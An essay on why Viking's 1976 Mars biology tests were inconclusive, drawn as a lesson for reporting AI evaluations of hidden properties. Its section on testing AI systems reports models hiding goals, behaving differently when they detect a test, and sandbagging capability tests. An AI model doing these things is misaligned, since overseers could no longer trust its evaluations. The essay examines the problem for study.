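# Viking's inconclusive search for life on Mars as a precedent for reporting AI evaluations that cannot settle a hidden property

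## What was Viking looking for, and what makes a property hidden?

In the summer of 1976, NASA's Viking mission put two robotic laboratories on Mars and used them to test the soil for living microbes. In *50 years ago, NASA sent 2 spacecraft to search for life*, Levine (2025), an atmospheric scientist who worked on the project, calls it the only direct search for extraterrestrial life so far. One of the tests met the criterion for life its planners had set beforehand. Results from the other instruments gave reasons for doubt, and scientists still disagree about what happened in the soil. On the fiftieth anniversary of the first landing, David (2026) reported in *Did Viking 1 find life on Mars 50 years ago?* that whether Viking found life is still unsettled.

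### The mission

Two identical spacecraft, each an orbiter carrying a lander, left Earth on August 20 and September 9, 1975. The first lander was due to separate from its orbiter on July 4, 1976, but pictures from orbit cast doubt on the chosen site, and controllers spent two more weeks finding a safer one. It landed on July 20 on Chryse Planitia, a plain in the northern hemisphere. The second landed on September 3 at Utopia Planitia, farther north. Engineers had designed the spacecraft to work for 60 days. According to NASA's mission overview, *Viking Project*, the second lander sent data until April 1980 and the first until November 1982.

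Each lander had a three-metre boom that scooped up soil and dropped it into instruments inside the lander's body. One of these was the biology instrument. Its builders, Brown, Adelson and colleagues (1978), report in *The Biology Instrument for the Viking Mars Mission* that it weighed 15.5 kilograms and fitted some 4,000 mechanical parts into about the volume of a small suitcase. It held three tests for metabolism, the chemical reactions by which an organism feeds, grows and gets rid of waste. Another instrument searched for organic molecules, the carbon compounds that make up all known life.

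- Pyrolytic Release kept soil in Mars-like air containing radioactive carbon gases, then checked whether any of that carbon had ended up in organic matter.
- Labeled Release wetted soil with a weak nutrient solution marked with radioactive carbon, then counted any radioactive gas that came off.
- Gas Exchange exposed soil first to water vapour and then to a rich nutrient broth, and tracked changes in the gases above it.
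- The gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, or GC-MS, heated soil in an oven and identified the vapours, organic ones included.

Conditions in the three metabolism tests ranged from close to those on Mars, with no added water or food, to close to those on Earth, with the soil partly submerged in broth. The biologists chose this range deliberately because nobody knew what a Martian microbe would tolerate or eat. NASA's *Viking 1 Early Results* (1976), a booklet published within weeks of the first landing, calls their position a paradox because the mission itself would gather much of the information they needed to design the tests.

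### Why life on Mars was a hidden property

A large animal would have been easy to recognise. Harold Klein, who led the Viking biology team, remarks in *The Viking Biology Experiments* (1992) that anyone can tell a mouse from a small pebble without analysing the mouse's amino acids, but adds that the pebble might be a small mushroom. The landers' cameras could make out objects a few millimetres across near the footpads. Nobody reported a creature in more than 4,500 pictures, though one group suggested that coloured patches on the rocks might be something like lichen. Microbes are far too small for such cameras to detect, so scientists would have to infer the presence of any microbes from what they did to their surroundings.

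The biology instrument measured how much of each gas was above the soil and how many radioactive decays the detectors counted per minute. Both microbes and lifeless chemistry can change those readings. For example, breaking down a nutrient releases carbon dioxide, whether a bacterium or a reactive mineral does it. The Viking scientists knew this well before launch. Norman Horowitz, who devised the Pyrolytic Release experiment, had already shown with colleagues that simulated sunlight produces organic compounds in a lifeless simulated Martian atmosphere. His experiment therefore filtered out the lamp's shortest ultraviolet wavelengths, which would have caused a false positive.

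That filter guarded against one source of false positives that the team had anticipated, but not against any they had missed. The *Community Report from the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (2022) notes that researchers have since proposed numerous non-biological explanations for the Labeled Release signal alone.

Life in the Martian soil was a hidden property, meaning one that nobody can observe directly and that investigators must infer from signals that other causes can also produce. A coin at the bottom of a murky pond is hard to see but not hidden in this sense, because someone can fish it out and look at it. Viking had no comparable way to observe life directly, and more readings of the same kind would have required the same inference.

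Ezell and Ezell (1984) put the second difficulty as a question in *On Mars*, their history of the project: "How do you detect something whose nature and existence are unknown?" A search for earthly bacteria can start from what those bacteria eat. The Viking team had to guess what Martian organisms might eat, and a wrong guess would have produced no signal whether or not the soil contained life.

### A mouse in the kitchen

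Suppose someone suspects there is a mouse in the house but never sees it, and leaves a biscuit on the floor overnight. If the biscuit is gone in the morning, that is a signal of a mouse, though ants or the dog might have taken it instead. If there is no mouse, the missing biscuit is a false positive, which is a signal when the property is absent. If there is a mouse but it wasn't hungry, the untouched biscuit is a false negative, meaning there is no signal even though the property is present.

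To test for ants, the householder puts out a second biscuit under wire mesh that lets ants through but keeps mice out. This is a control, a comparison run designed to rule out one rival explanation. If the open biscuit disappears and the covered one remains, ants didn't take it. But the mesh also keeps the dog out, so the householder still can't tell whether a mouse or the dog took it.

Viking's control worked the same way. The instrument could heat a soil sample to about 160 °C for three hours, which kills microbes in soil on Earth, and then repeat the test. A signal that survived the heating was very unlikely to be biological, but one that vanished might have come from either microbes or a compound that heat also destroys. Klein judged in 1992 that the heat control had not been enough to determine whether the signal in one of the three tests was biological.

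Sensitivity is the probability that a test gives a signal when the property is present. If a mouse living in the kitchen takes a biscuit left out overnight on six nights out of ten, the sensitivity is 0.6. Assuming nothing else takes the biscuit, a householder who began at even odds and finds one untouched should now put the chance of a mouse at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 per cent. Five untouched biscuits reduce it to about 1 per cent, but only if each night is an independent trial. If this particular mouse dislikes biscuits, fifty nights give hardly more evidence than one, and a different bait, such as cheese, would be a better test.

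The Viking planners reasoned in much this way. Klein records that they flew several tests with different assumptions to reduce the risk of a false negative, and added the heat control to reduce the risk of a false positive. But they could not measure how sensitive the tests were to Martian life, because nobody had a Martian microbe to try them on. NASA scientists had tried out instruments in the Dry Valleys of Antarctica and the Atacama desert in Chile, but such trials only show how a test responds to Earth microbes in harsh places. Two of the three Viking tests also wetted the soil, and Klein points out that water could well destroy organisms adapted to such a dry planet.

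### Four ways a test can end

A test can have at least four outcomes, though people often talk as though it either finds the thing or doesn't. Much of the trouble over Viking comes from confusing these outcomes.

| Outcome | What the tester has | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | A signal, and good grounds for rejecting the rival explanations | Open biscuit gone, covered one intact, dog away all week |
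| Not detected | No signal | Biscuit untouched this morning |
| Shown absent | No signal from a test with known, high sensitivity | Biscuits untouched for weeks, in a house where mice always take them |
| Inconclusive | Evidence that leaves both presence and absence credible | Open biscuit gone, covered one intact, dog at home |

"Not detected" describes what the instrument registered. The other three are judgements about the world, and each needs an argument as well as the reading. To get from "not detected" to "shown absent", investigators need a figure for the test's sensitivity, and none existed for Martian life. NASA's 1976 booklet warned that if none of the tests reacted, this "would not necessarily indicate the absence of life", since the assumptions about Martian organisms might all be wrong or the landing site might be barren. *Enhancing Mars Life Explorer (MLE) with True Agnostic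 Life Detection Capabilities* (2025) draws the same lesson from the mission.

Every test did react, and the outcome was inconclusive. The National Academies' *Post-Viking Biology Strategy for Mars* states that Viking "has not determined whether life exists on Mars". On its current page about *Viking 2*, the second spacecraft, NASA says that neither spacecraft "found traces of life". A specialist can defend that wording, but most other readers will probably take it to mean that Viking searched properly and found Mars lifeless, rather than that its results were inconclusive.

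### Testing AI systems

AI developers now face a similar problem. They train a modern AI model rather than write it rule by rule, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs fit an enormous body of examples, and then refine it with further rounds of feedback. The resulting model can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on its own. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers cannot fully predict what such a model will do, and that researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output. So people run evaluations, which are planned tests meant to show whether an AI system has a given capability, disposition or other property.

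The evaluator usually gives the model a set of tasks or puts it in a staged situation, records what it writes and does, and scores the record. This is enough for many purposes. For example, a model that produces a working program has shown that it can write one. Before releasing a model, companies use evaluations to judge risks such as whether it could help a novice develop a biological weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards because their tests could not rule this out.

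Some of the properties people most want to know about are hidden in the Viking sense. One is a concealed goal, an aim that conflicts with what the developers intended and that the model's outputs don't reveal. Good behaviour in a test could come from a model with no such goal or from one that behaves well when it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that when a model can adapt its behaviour to signs of being tested, a finite record of that behaviour is not enough to identify the disposition behind it.

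Evidence about a model's hidden capabilities is more lopsided. Success on a test is usually good evidence that the model has the capability, although a model can sometimes reach the right answer on a multiple-choice test by a shortcut. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments, some models have scored lower than usual when told that a high score would bring restrictions.

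Another hidden property is consciousness, or whether being the system feels like anything at all. Asking the model doesn't help much. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that because models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their experiences, training would produce a moving account of an inner life whether or not the model had one. Denials are no easier to interpret. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) put more than a hundred questions to several models. The models consistently denied being sentient, and their internal activity showed no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. This is evidence about what the models, in some functional sense, believe about themselves, but Kaiser and Enderby say that whether they are sentient "has no empirical answer".

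Consciousness also lacks an agreed measure, even for animals. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a model for combining theories of consciousness with evidence about a system. Its illustrative results for current language models ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the theories favoured and the reading of the evidence. They warn against treating this as a measured range; it shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions. The Viking biologists faced a similar problem because they had no Martian microbe on which to check their tests.

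An evaluator whose test cannot settle whether a model has a concealed goal still has to report a result. "We found no concealed goal" may be true but mislead almost every reader, and "we cannot rule one out" is true of nearly any model under nearly any test. Viking's scientists faced the same problem with the world's press waiting, and the fifty years of argument since then have shown how well their wording worked. The question is whether their experience shows how to report an inconclusive test. There appears to be no published work that uses Viking this way, so the comparison needs a justification, which starts with what the four instruments recorded.

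## What did the four instruments measure, and what did each find?

On July 28, 1976, eight days after landing, the first lander's arm scooped up soil from a smooth patch at Chryse and dropped it into a hopper on top of the lander. A sieve held back anything wider than two millimetres, and a distributor divided the rest among the three metabolism tests. Leftover soil stayed in the hopper, in the dark and exposed to the Martian air, at 10 to 26 °C, far warmer than the ground outside. The two landers ran 26 incubations, and some of the most informative used soil that had been in the hopper for weeks or months.

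### Labeled Release

Gilbert Levin and Patricia Straat, of the Maryland company Biospherics, were looking for organisms that live on ready-made food. They assumed, according to the *Archive of Viking Lander 1 and 2 Labeled Release Biology Experiment Data* in NASA's Planetary Data System, that Martian life was carbon-based, could digest at least one of the compounds they supplied, and would give off a gas containing carbon. The food was a solution of seven simple compounds in water: formate, glycolate, glycine, and both mirror-image forms of alanine and of lactate. They picked compounds that probably formed on the young Mars, that a wide range of Earth microbes digest, and that seemed unlikely to react with the soil by themselves. They kept the solution weak in case any of the compounds were poisonous to Martian organisms.

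The instrument sealed half a cubic centimetre of soil in a small cell and added helium to keep water from boiling in the thin Martian air. It then injected 0.115 millilitres of nutrient, about two drops. A bent tube from the cell let gas reach the radiation detectors but kept out liquid and dust. The detectors were already registering about 500 to 950 counts per minute, mostly from the lander's nuclear power source, and the analysts subtracted this background.

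The first injection took place on July 30. According to *On Mars*, the count rose sharply and levelled off at about 10,000 per minute. Three more runs on fresh soil, two of them at Utopia, gave much the same curve. In Biospherics' *Analysis and Interpretation of Viking Labeled Release Experimental Results* (1979), the peaks of these four runs range from 11,000 to 16,000 per minute. The other five runs used soil that had first been heated or stored.

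| Soil in the Labeled Release cell | Runs | Radioactive gas after the first injection |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, including one sample from under a rock | 4 | Peak of 11,000–16,000 counts per minute |
| Heated to 160 °C for three hours | 1 | Rapid release gone |
| Heated to about 51 °C for three hours | 1 | Reduced and erratic |
| Heated to about 46 °C for three hours | 1 | 54–80 per cent lower |
| Stored for 141 sols at 10–26 °C | 1 | 80–93 per cent lower |
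| Stored for 84 sols at about 7 °C | 1 | More than 90 per cent lower |

The 160 °C run was the planned control, and its result met the criterion for life set before launch. The team then chose gentler heat, near 50 °C, for the controls at Utopia, hoping to distinguish fragile organisms from sturdier chemicals. The sample from under the rock tested whether ultraviolet light had made the soil reactive, and this shaded soil gave the usual response.

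The run on soil stored for 84 sols is weak evidence. The instrument had frozen beforehand, which may have ruptured a nutrient line, and there was barely enough nutrient left for one dose. The soil being tested also lay on top of old soil in a used cell. The other storage run had none of these problems, and Biospherics considered that run's result sound.

About a week into most runs, the instrument injected a second dose. A thriving population should have eaten it and given off more gas. Instead the count jumped briefly, fell by about a third, and then rose very slowly. The count fell because carbon dioxide dissolves in water and the added liquid absorbed some of the gas, an effect Biospherics reproduced in the laboratory. But there was no new burst, so whatever had produced the gas was no longer working after seven sols. It could have been a chemical that had run out or organisms that had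 died in the wet soil.

The amount of gas was also a clue to its source. The seven compounds contain 17 carbon atoms in total, and in a single dose each of these positions carried enough radioactivity for about 15,000 counts per minute. The peaks from fresh soil therefore matched the complete breakdown of about one carbon position. Formate, which has only one carbon atom and oxidises easily, was the obvious candidate. But when controllers warmed the damp soil to 50 °C at the end of the 141-sol storage run, it released trapped gas that added about 18,000 counts per minute. If fresh soil trapped as much, at least two carbon positions must have broken down, and formate alone could not be the source.

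At first, Levin was cautious. He told reporters on July 31 that it was far too early to call the response positive, and two days later that he saw no sign of cells doubling. The curve didn't fit a familiar chemical reaction either, because it started fast and then took unusually long to level off. In their abstract, Levin and Straat (1977) stressed how repeatable the response was, calling the production of gas "remarkably uniform". Levin came to think that each new result made a chemical explanation harder to find but still allowed for biology.

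Biospherics also tried the nutrient on scrapings from inside an Antarctic rock, where microbes live about a centimetre below the surface. The scrapings gave off roughly as much gas as a Martian sample, though the gas rose somewhat differently over time, and about ten times as much as a heated duplicate of the scrapings. Sparse life in a cold desert can therefore produce a signal of this size, which removes one possible objection to the biological interpretation but adds little support for it.

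### Gas Exchange

Of the three experiments, Vance Oyama's tested for the most Earth-like life. He expected something like ordinary soil bacteria, which would feed on a rich broth containing vitamins and change the mixture of gases around them.

The instrument sealed soil in a chamber with Martian air, then added carbon dioxide and a measured amount of krypton as a reference for measuring the other gases. It also let in half a millilitre of broth but kept the liquid below the soil, so only water vapour reached the sample for six sols. A gas chromatograph, which separates a mixture into its component gases, periodically analysed the air above the soil. After the six sols, the instrument added enough broth to wet the soil.

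Oxygen appeared unexpectedly before any food had touched the soil. The biology team's first paper, *The Viking Biological Investigation* (1976), reports a substantial amount in the first analysis, 2.8 hours after the humidifying began. *On Mars* records that this was about 15 times as much as the scientists could trace to the Martian air or to impurities in their own gases. A day later there was 30 per cent more. Norman Horowitz, who ran the Pyrolytic Release experiment, gave a much larger total for Chryse in *Scientific American* in November 1977, about 200 times the starting amount in little more than a sol. Carbon dioxide rose about fivefold, probably because water vapour pushed it off the surfaces of the dry grains.

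The release of gas then died away, whereas a growing population of microbes would have made it speed up. Wetting the soil with broth released more carbon dioxide, but the oxygen decreased. Horowitz attributed the drop in oxygen to a reaction with the vitamin C in the broth, and he called this stage of the experiment "anticlimactic". If Martian soil had contained bacteria like those in garden soil, this stage should have detected them.

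Heating tests settled most of the remaining doubt about whether the oxygen release was biological. Klein reports in *The Viking Biology Results* that soil still released oxygen after being heated to sterilising temperatures and after about five months of storage, and that soils containing more water released less oxygen. Oyama said publicly in early 1977 that there was no need to invoke biology. McKay (2004), in *What Is Life—and How Do We Search for It in Other Worlds?*, also doubts a living source because the reaction was very fast and heating didn't stop it.

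### Pyrolytic Release

Horowitz's experiment added no food and, in most runs, no water. Its only assumption was that some Martian organisms build their bodies from carbon dioxide or carbon monoxide, both found in Martian air. On Earth, plants do this with light and some microbes do it in the dark.

*The case for extant life on Mars* (Spacek, Abraham and Benner, 2026) reconstructs the procedure. The instrument sealed a quarter of a cubic centimetre of soil in a chamber with Martian air, added radioactive carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide, and left it for five days, usually under a lamp. It then warmed the soil to 120 °C and vented the leftover gas. Next it heated the soil to about 635 °C, hot enough to break any organic matter into small vapours, and swept these through a trap that was meant to hold organic fragments and let carbon dioxide and carbon monoxide pass. A counter recorded the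 radioactivity of the gas that passed through as Peak 1. Finally, the instrument heated the trap, where copper oxide burned the captured fragments to carbon dioxide, which the counter recorded as Peak 2.

Peak 2 was the key measurement because it was supposed to represent carbon that had moved from the air into organic matter. A little stray gas always got into it, so the team subtracted a background of 28.8 disintegrations per minute plus 0.0000284 times Peak 1. A disintegration is one radioactive decay, whether or not it is detected, so these figures are not on the same scale as the Labeled Release counts. In the first Martian run, Peak 1 was 67,464, which gives a background of 30.7. The net signal was 842, with an uncertainty of 29.

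In tests before launch, more than 80 analyses of sterilised Earth soils gave no significant Peak 2, while soils with about a hundred active cells usually gave one. On Mars, nine runs gave usable results. They are labelled C for Chryse and U for Utopia, and the lamp was on in all but U1 and U3.

| Run | Soil and treatment | Net Peak 2 (disintegrations per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Fresh | 842 ± 29 |
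| C2 | Same scoop as C1; stored 19 sols, then 175 °C for three hours | 105 ± 29.5 |
| C3 | Fresh | 214.5 ± 28 |
| C4 | Fresh | 289 ± 31 |
| C5 | Same scoop as C4; stored 69 sols, water vapour added and vented, 120 °C for a minute or two, then about 90 °C for 112 minutes | 275 ± 29 |
| C6 | Same scoop as C4; stored 139 sols, water vapour added | 255 ± 31 |
| U1 | Fresh, dark | 178 ± 31 |
| U2 | Fresh, water vapour added | −7 ± 28 |
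| U3 | Fresh, from under a rock, dark | 36 ± 35 |

Seven of the nine signals were statistically significant, but they were tiny. The largest corresponds to between 10 and 30 trillionths of a mole of carbon, roughly the amount in a thousand *E. coli* bacteria. Labeled Release had turned hundreds of times as much carbon into gas per unit volume of soil.

The drop from C1 to C2 looks like the effect of heat on something alive. The C2 sample had also been stored, but storage probably didn't cause the drop, because C4, C5 and C6 came from a single scoop and gave nearly equal signals over 139 sols. A bigger worry is that the drop depends heavily on C1, whose signal was about three times as strong as any other run's. No other scoop went through the 175 °C treatment, so nobody knows whether the weaker signals would have fallen in the same proportion.

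In C5, by contrast, heating the sample at about 90 °C for nearly two hours made no measurable difference. Horowitz thought that Martian microbes, used to a freezing planet, could not have survived that, and the result did much to turn him against a biological explanation. The team's first paper, in September 1976, had reported that heating a duplicate sample prevented the conversion of gas into organic matter. By 1977 Horowitz and his colleagues regarded the 105 left in C2 as a small but real signal, and judged a biological origin unlikely. Spacek and colleagues dispute that judgement and favour a biological explanation.

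Horowitz had no good chemical explanation for the positive results. He had designed the instrument to shut out non-biological sources of organic matter, and he called the results "startling". The abstract of Klein (1978) still describes them as difficult to interpret. The two blanks from Utopia don't help much, because the radiation counter on that lander had a slow leak, and gas escaping before the count could have hidden a weak signal. Engineers corrected for the leak, but Spacek and colleagues found that the published summaries give neither the size of the corrections nor their uncertainty.

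### The search for organic molecules

The GC-MS looked for organic compounds rather than biological activity. It rested on the assumption that living things consist of carbon compounds, and that some of these, or their remains, would be in the soil. Finding them would not have shown life, since meteorites carry organic compounds too, but scientists looked to the instrument to settle the question if the biology results were unclear. It could detect molecules with three or more carbon atoms at a few parts per billion, and smaller ones at a few parts per million.

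The team ran the first analysis without knowing how much soil, if any, the instrument had received. *On Mars* reports that the sensor meant to confirm a full load gave no signal, and the sampling arm then jammed before it could deliver another. One of the ovens had already failed in flight, leaving two. Because the biology results looked so strange, the team decided to heat whatever was in the chamber. On August 6 the instrument held it at 200 °C for thirty seconds and detected no organic compounds, but the team had expected few at that temperature. On August 12 it heated the same sample to 500 °C and detected a lot of water but still no organic compounds.

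Gerald Soffen, the project scientist, had bet a colleague a dollar that the oven was empty, because he was sure Mars had some sort of organic matter. The data showed soil in the oven. "That's the ball game," he recalled telling himself. "No organics on Mars, no life on Mars." Further heatings at both sites, with two samples at each, gave the same result.

The GC-MS detected traces of two simple chlorine compounds, chloromethane and dichloromethane. The team attributed them to contamination from Earth, so the instrument had found no organic matter that anyone in 1976 recognised as Martian. The contamination explanation came into question after a later lander found perchlorate.

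Klaus Biemann, who led the work, drew a narrower conclusion than Soffen's. He pointed out that living cells on Earth are accompanied by a hundred to ten thousand times their weight in organic waste and remains. Microbes that behaved like ours should therefore have left plenty of organic matter to find, and the instrument could have detected less than typical Antarctic soil contains. But he allowed that organisms on a planet with so little organic material might waste almost none of it. The null result was also compatible with the Pyrolytic Release signal, because the organic matter in that experiment was far too little for the GC-MS to detect. The null result limited how much organic matter, and so how much Earth-like life, the soil could contain.

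The apparent lack of organic compounds in the soil was odd even if Mars was lifeless, because meteorites must have been delivering them for billions of years. Either they lay deeper than the lander's arm could dig or, as Biemann thought more likely, something had destroyed them.

### The peroxide explanation

That substance might also have caused misleading results in the biology experiments. The leading candidate was hydrogen peroxide or a related compound, such as a metal peroxide or superoxide, all of which readily give up oxygen. Sunlight could make hydrogen peroxide in the Martian atmosphere, and it would then settle onto the ground.

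In his 1977 article, Horowitz went through the results one by one. Peroxides break down in the presence of water and iron compounds, and Martian soil is about 13 per cent iron, so damp air would release a burst of oxygen in the Gas Exchange chamber. In the Labeled Release cell, peroxide would attack the formate:

HCOOH + H₂O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

That experiment released slightly less gas than this reaction would yield if it used up all the formate. The first wetting would destroy any remaining peroxide, leaving none to react with the second dose. A strongly oxidising soil would also help explain the missing organic matter.

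This explanation is attractive because it uses ordinary chemistry and covers three of the four instruments. It has trouble with heat, and the objections on this point come mainly from Biospherics, where the experiment's founders had an obvious stake in the answer. Their tests were still fair to the rival explanation. They found that hydrogen peroxide in a replica of the flight instrument gave a curve strikingly like the one from Mars, but calcium peroxide, calcium superoxide, an iron oxide and soil treated with ultraviolet light did not.

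The heating and storage runs give an estimate of how quickly the Martian agent decayed. If it broke down at a constant rate *k* per hour, the fraction left after *t* hours is e^(−*kt*). A loss of 54 to 80 per cent in three hours at 46 °C gives a *k* of 0.26 to 0.54. A loss of 80 to 93 per cent over 141 sols, at an average of about 15 °C, gives roughly 0.0005 to 0.0008. This steep change with temperature is normal for a chemical reaction and not far from that of hydrogen peroxide. But at 46 °C the Martian agent decayed tens of thousands of times faster than concentrated peroxide, which loses only about 0.001 per cent an hour at 50 °C, a *k* of 0.00001.

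A mineral in the soil could have sped up the breakdown. Peroxide can also evaporate, particularly in thin air, but the replica lost too much of it this way to match the Mars results. Three hours at 50 °C removed all the peroxide in the replica, while on Mars a fifth to nearly half of the activity remained after heating at 46 °C. Peroxide was also unstable on fine dust like that of the Martian surface. Biospherics concluded that peroxide could explain the signal only if it formed a complex with the soil that kept it from evaporating and preserved it on the ground, but made it break down at 50 °C. Nobody had found such a complex or shown that it couldn't exist.

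The peroxide explanation also doesn't account for Pyrolytic Release, where carbon from the air was apparently becoming organic matter in a soil that should have oxidized it. To explain all three biology experiments, Oyama proposed that sunlight had turned some of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide into a reddish carbon-based polymer, which could take up the radioactive gas and mimic newly made organic matter. Superoxides would supply the oxygen in his own experiment, and hydrogen peroxide the gas in Levin's, with an iron oxide called maghemite as the catalyst. The scheme was ingenious and fit the results of all three, but it required several chemicals that Viking had not identified, and many of his colleagues did not accept it.

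### Why the four results were harder to read together

Klein said years later that any one of the three biology experiments would have been misleading if flown alone. Labeled Release would have given a plausible sign of life, as McKay says. Gas Exchange would have shown a reactive soil with no bacteria, and Pyrolytic Release would have given a faint hint of something that builds organic matter. If Viking had carried only the GC-MS, most people would probably have agreed with Soffen.

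No simple explanation fits the results from all four instruments well. A single chemical agent, for example, can't easily explain the effects of heat and storage. The source of the oxygen withstood sterilising heat, whatever released the labelled gas lost more than half its activity at 46 °C, and whatever fixed carbon from the air was unaffected by 90 °C but apparently much weaker after 175 °C. Months of storage greatly reduced only the release of labelled gas. A chemical explanation therefore needs at least two agents and probably three, and in 1977 nobody had identified any of them in the soil.

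Biology does not explain the results any better. A single kind of organism would have to digest less than half as much food after three hours at 46 °C, yet fix about as much carbon as before after nearly two hours at 90 °C. Two kinds of organism could produce both results, but both would have to live in soil where the GC-MS found no remains of organisms, and a chemical would still have to be the source of the oxygen. It is reasonable to suspect that this reactive chemical caused the other signals too, but that is far from demonstrated.

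Each instrument tested a different guess about Martian organisms, under different conditions, so the scientists could not settle the question by counting two results for life and two against. Oyama's broth fed nothing, which is strong evidence against ordinary bacteria but almost none against an organism that lives on air and cannot tolerate being wet. The negative GC-MS result bears on how many cells there could be, while the Labeled Release result bears on whether anything was active.

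The table sets out how each result looked by the end of the 1970s.

| Instrument | Result | Biological reading | Chemical reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled Release | Rapid release of labelled gas; none after 160 °C, much less after 46 °C or long storage; no new burst after a second dose | Fragile microbes digested the nutrient, then died | Peroxide or a similar oxidant broke down the nutrient and ran out; its sensitivity to heat unexplained |
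| Gas Exchange | Burst of oxygen from damp air alone; survived sterilising heat and months of storage | Weak: too fast, too brief and too resistant to heat | Water released oxygen from peroxides or superoxides |
| Pyrolytic Release | Small signal in seven of nine runs; unchanged after about 90 °C, 88 per cent lower after storage and 175 °C | Heat-tolerant microbes built organic matter from gases in the air | An unidentified mineral reaction, or Oyama's carbon polymer |
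| GC-MS | No recognised Martian organics at parts per billion; traces of chlorine compounds | Very few cells, or cells that waste almost nothing | No life at the sites, and oxidants or sunlight destroyed organics from meteorites |

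## Why did meeting the criterion for life not settle the question?

Of the three metabolism tests, only Labeled Release met the standard for life that scientists had set for it before launch. Under that standard, if fresh soil gave off radioactive gas after a dose of nutrient, the instrument would heat another portion of the same soil to 160 °C for three hours and repeat the run. If the heated soil gave off far less gas or none, the first signal would count as biological. If it gave off about as much as before, the team would attribute the signal to chemistry.

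The criterion for life depended mainly on the heated control. *The Viking Mission search for life on Mars* (Klein, Lederberg and colleagues, 1976), published less than three weeks before the first landing, treated a signal from fresh soil as only a "presumptive positive result". Levin explains in *Resolving the Issue of Extant Life on Mars* that the planners chose this control because they thought the heat would kill microbes but spare the chemicals most likely to cause a false positive.

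On Mars, the rapid release of gas disappeared after heating, so Viking had met the criterion for life agreed before launch. Klein and most of his colleagues nevertheless came to attribute the signal to something other than life. Levin and Straat objected that the experiment had passed its test and the scientists had then disregarded the result.

### How the scientists validated the rule

*Studies Related to the Development of the Viking 1975 Labeled Release Experiment* (DeVincenzi and Deal, 1976) describes some of the groundwork, done at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The researchers put a fifth of a gram of soil in a glass tube with radioactive nutrient and used treated filter paper to trap the carbon dioxide that came off. Their main soil, a clay loam from San Francisco, held about ten million bacteria per gram. They killed the microbes in some samples by four methods to see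 how close to zero the gas release would fall.

| Treatment of the soil | Counts per minute collected over 121 hours | Share of the untreated soil's release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 715,000 | 100% |
| Gamma radiation | 19,500 | 2.7% |
| Germicide | 17,500 | 2.4% |
| Pressurised steam, then dry heat | 5,240 | 0.7% |
| Dry heat, 160 °C for three hours | 5,100 | 0.7% |
| No soil, nutrient alone | 2,840 | 0.4% |

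(The equipment differed from the flight instrument, so these counts are not comparable with the ones from Mars.)

Dry heat left the least activity, and these results helped to establish three hours at 160 °C as the Viking control. In a soil this rich in bacteria, the heated sample was easy to tell from the living one, but this was harder in soils with few organisms. It took about 100,000 organisms to produce a clear response within the first two hours, though a culture that began with only 100 cells gave a detectable signal after 30 hours because the cells had time to multiply. DeVincenzi and Deal cautioned that the small release from sterilised soil could matter when judging a thinly populated one. They also advised care in using one soil to predict another, because a creek-bed sample reacted very differently from the others.

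Levin describes a much larger programme of thousands of laboratory and field tests, covering bacteria, algae, fungi, lichens and soils from extreme environments. Every sample that showed life by a standard method also gave a Labeled Release signal. Chemical false positives appeared when the researchers added reactive chemicals to soil, and at a few field sites with extremely acidic ground. Each time, the signal survived heating, so the control revealed the false positive. This good record explains why the team trusted the rule.

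At about the time the first lander began work, Klein published a summary saying that extensive testing on Earth soils made it "extremely unlikely that a false positive result will be obtained", as quoted in Time's *New Thoughts On Mars*.

Klein (1976) was more guarded in *General Constraints on the Viking Biology Investigation*, dated June 1. He called the team's incomplete knowledge of Mars the most important limitation of the study, and said nobody had any information about the chemical composition of the surface. No instrument had performed all three biology experiments acceptably on soil, and no lander had gone through a full rehearsal of scooping up Earth soil and analysing it. The instruments that flew had never handled soil, because cleaning them afterwards would have meant taking them apart. Klein and colleagues called the test programme "less than optimal" but good enough to trust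 the equipment.

They were right on that last point, since Labeled Release worked very well on Mars, but the soil caused a problem. Klein based his reassurance on how often lifeless soils on Earth produce a false positive, while the mission's scientists needed to know how often lifeless soils on Mars would.

### What heating could not separate

The control could expose a false positive only if the chemical responsible was stable at 160 °C. A chemical that broke down in the heat would meet the criterion for life, just as a microbe would.

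Tests on Earth soils were a poor way to discover this weakness. Almost all soil on Earth is full of microbes, so researchers who want a lifeless sample usually have to sterilise it, most obviously with heat. But heat also destroys any fragile, reactive chemicals in the soil, so researchers can't see what those chemicals would have done. Most Earth soils are also damp, so peroxides wouldn't last long in them. The acid soils that gave false positives in Levin's experiment happened to contain more heat-resistant chemicals, which the control was well suited to detect.

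The Ames measurements contain a hint of the problem. With the counts from nutrient alone subtracted, the irradiated soil released about seven times as much as the heated soil. Something in it had survived a heavy dose of radiation but would not have survived the heating. DeVincenzi and Deal suggested hardy organisms, enzymes left behind by dead ones, or some property of the soil itself. An enzyme outside a cell illustrates the difficulty, because living things make it and heat usually destroys it, but it isn't alive. The effect was so much smaller than the signal from living soil that it gave little cause for alarm at the time.

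After the mission, chemists found clearer examples, several of which Klein (1979) reviewed in *Simulation of the Viking Biology Experiments*. Ponnamperuma and colleagues found that hematite, an iron oxide, released carbon dioxide from the Viking nutrient after exposure to ultraviolet light. Heating the exposed mineral first prevented this. Imshenetskii and Murzakov reported that ordinary limonite, a rusty iron ore, broke down formate and other simple acids in the nutrient, but not after the heat treatment Viking had used. Both minerals would have met the criterion for life set before launch.

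Neither satisfactorily explains what happened on Mars. For example, ultraviolet light, which is plentiful on the Martian surface, made the limonite less active. Other materials matched different parts of the evidence. An iron-rich clay reproduced the shape of the Martian curve but not the effect of heat. Oyama's group matched the curve in fine detail with hydrogen peroxide and an iron oxide, but did not test the effect of heat.

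Levin maintains that nobody has reproduced both the Martian signal and its controls without life. He has a point if a single lifeless material must match every result, including the large loss of activity at only 46 °C. But one lifeless material that meets the criterion is enough to show that the criterion was unreliable, even if it doesn't match every result.

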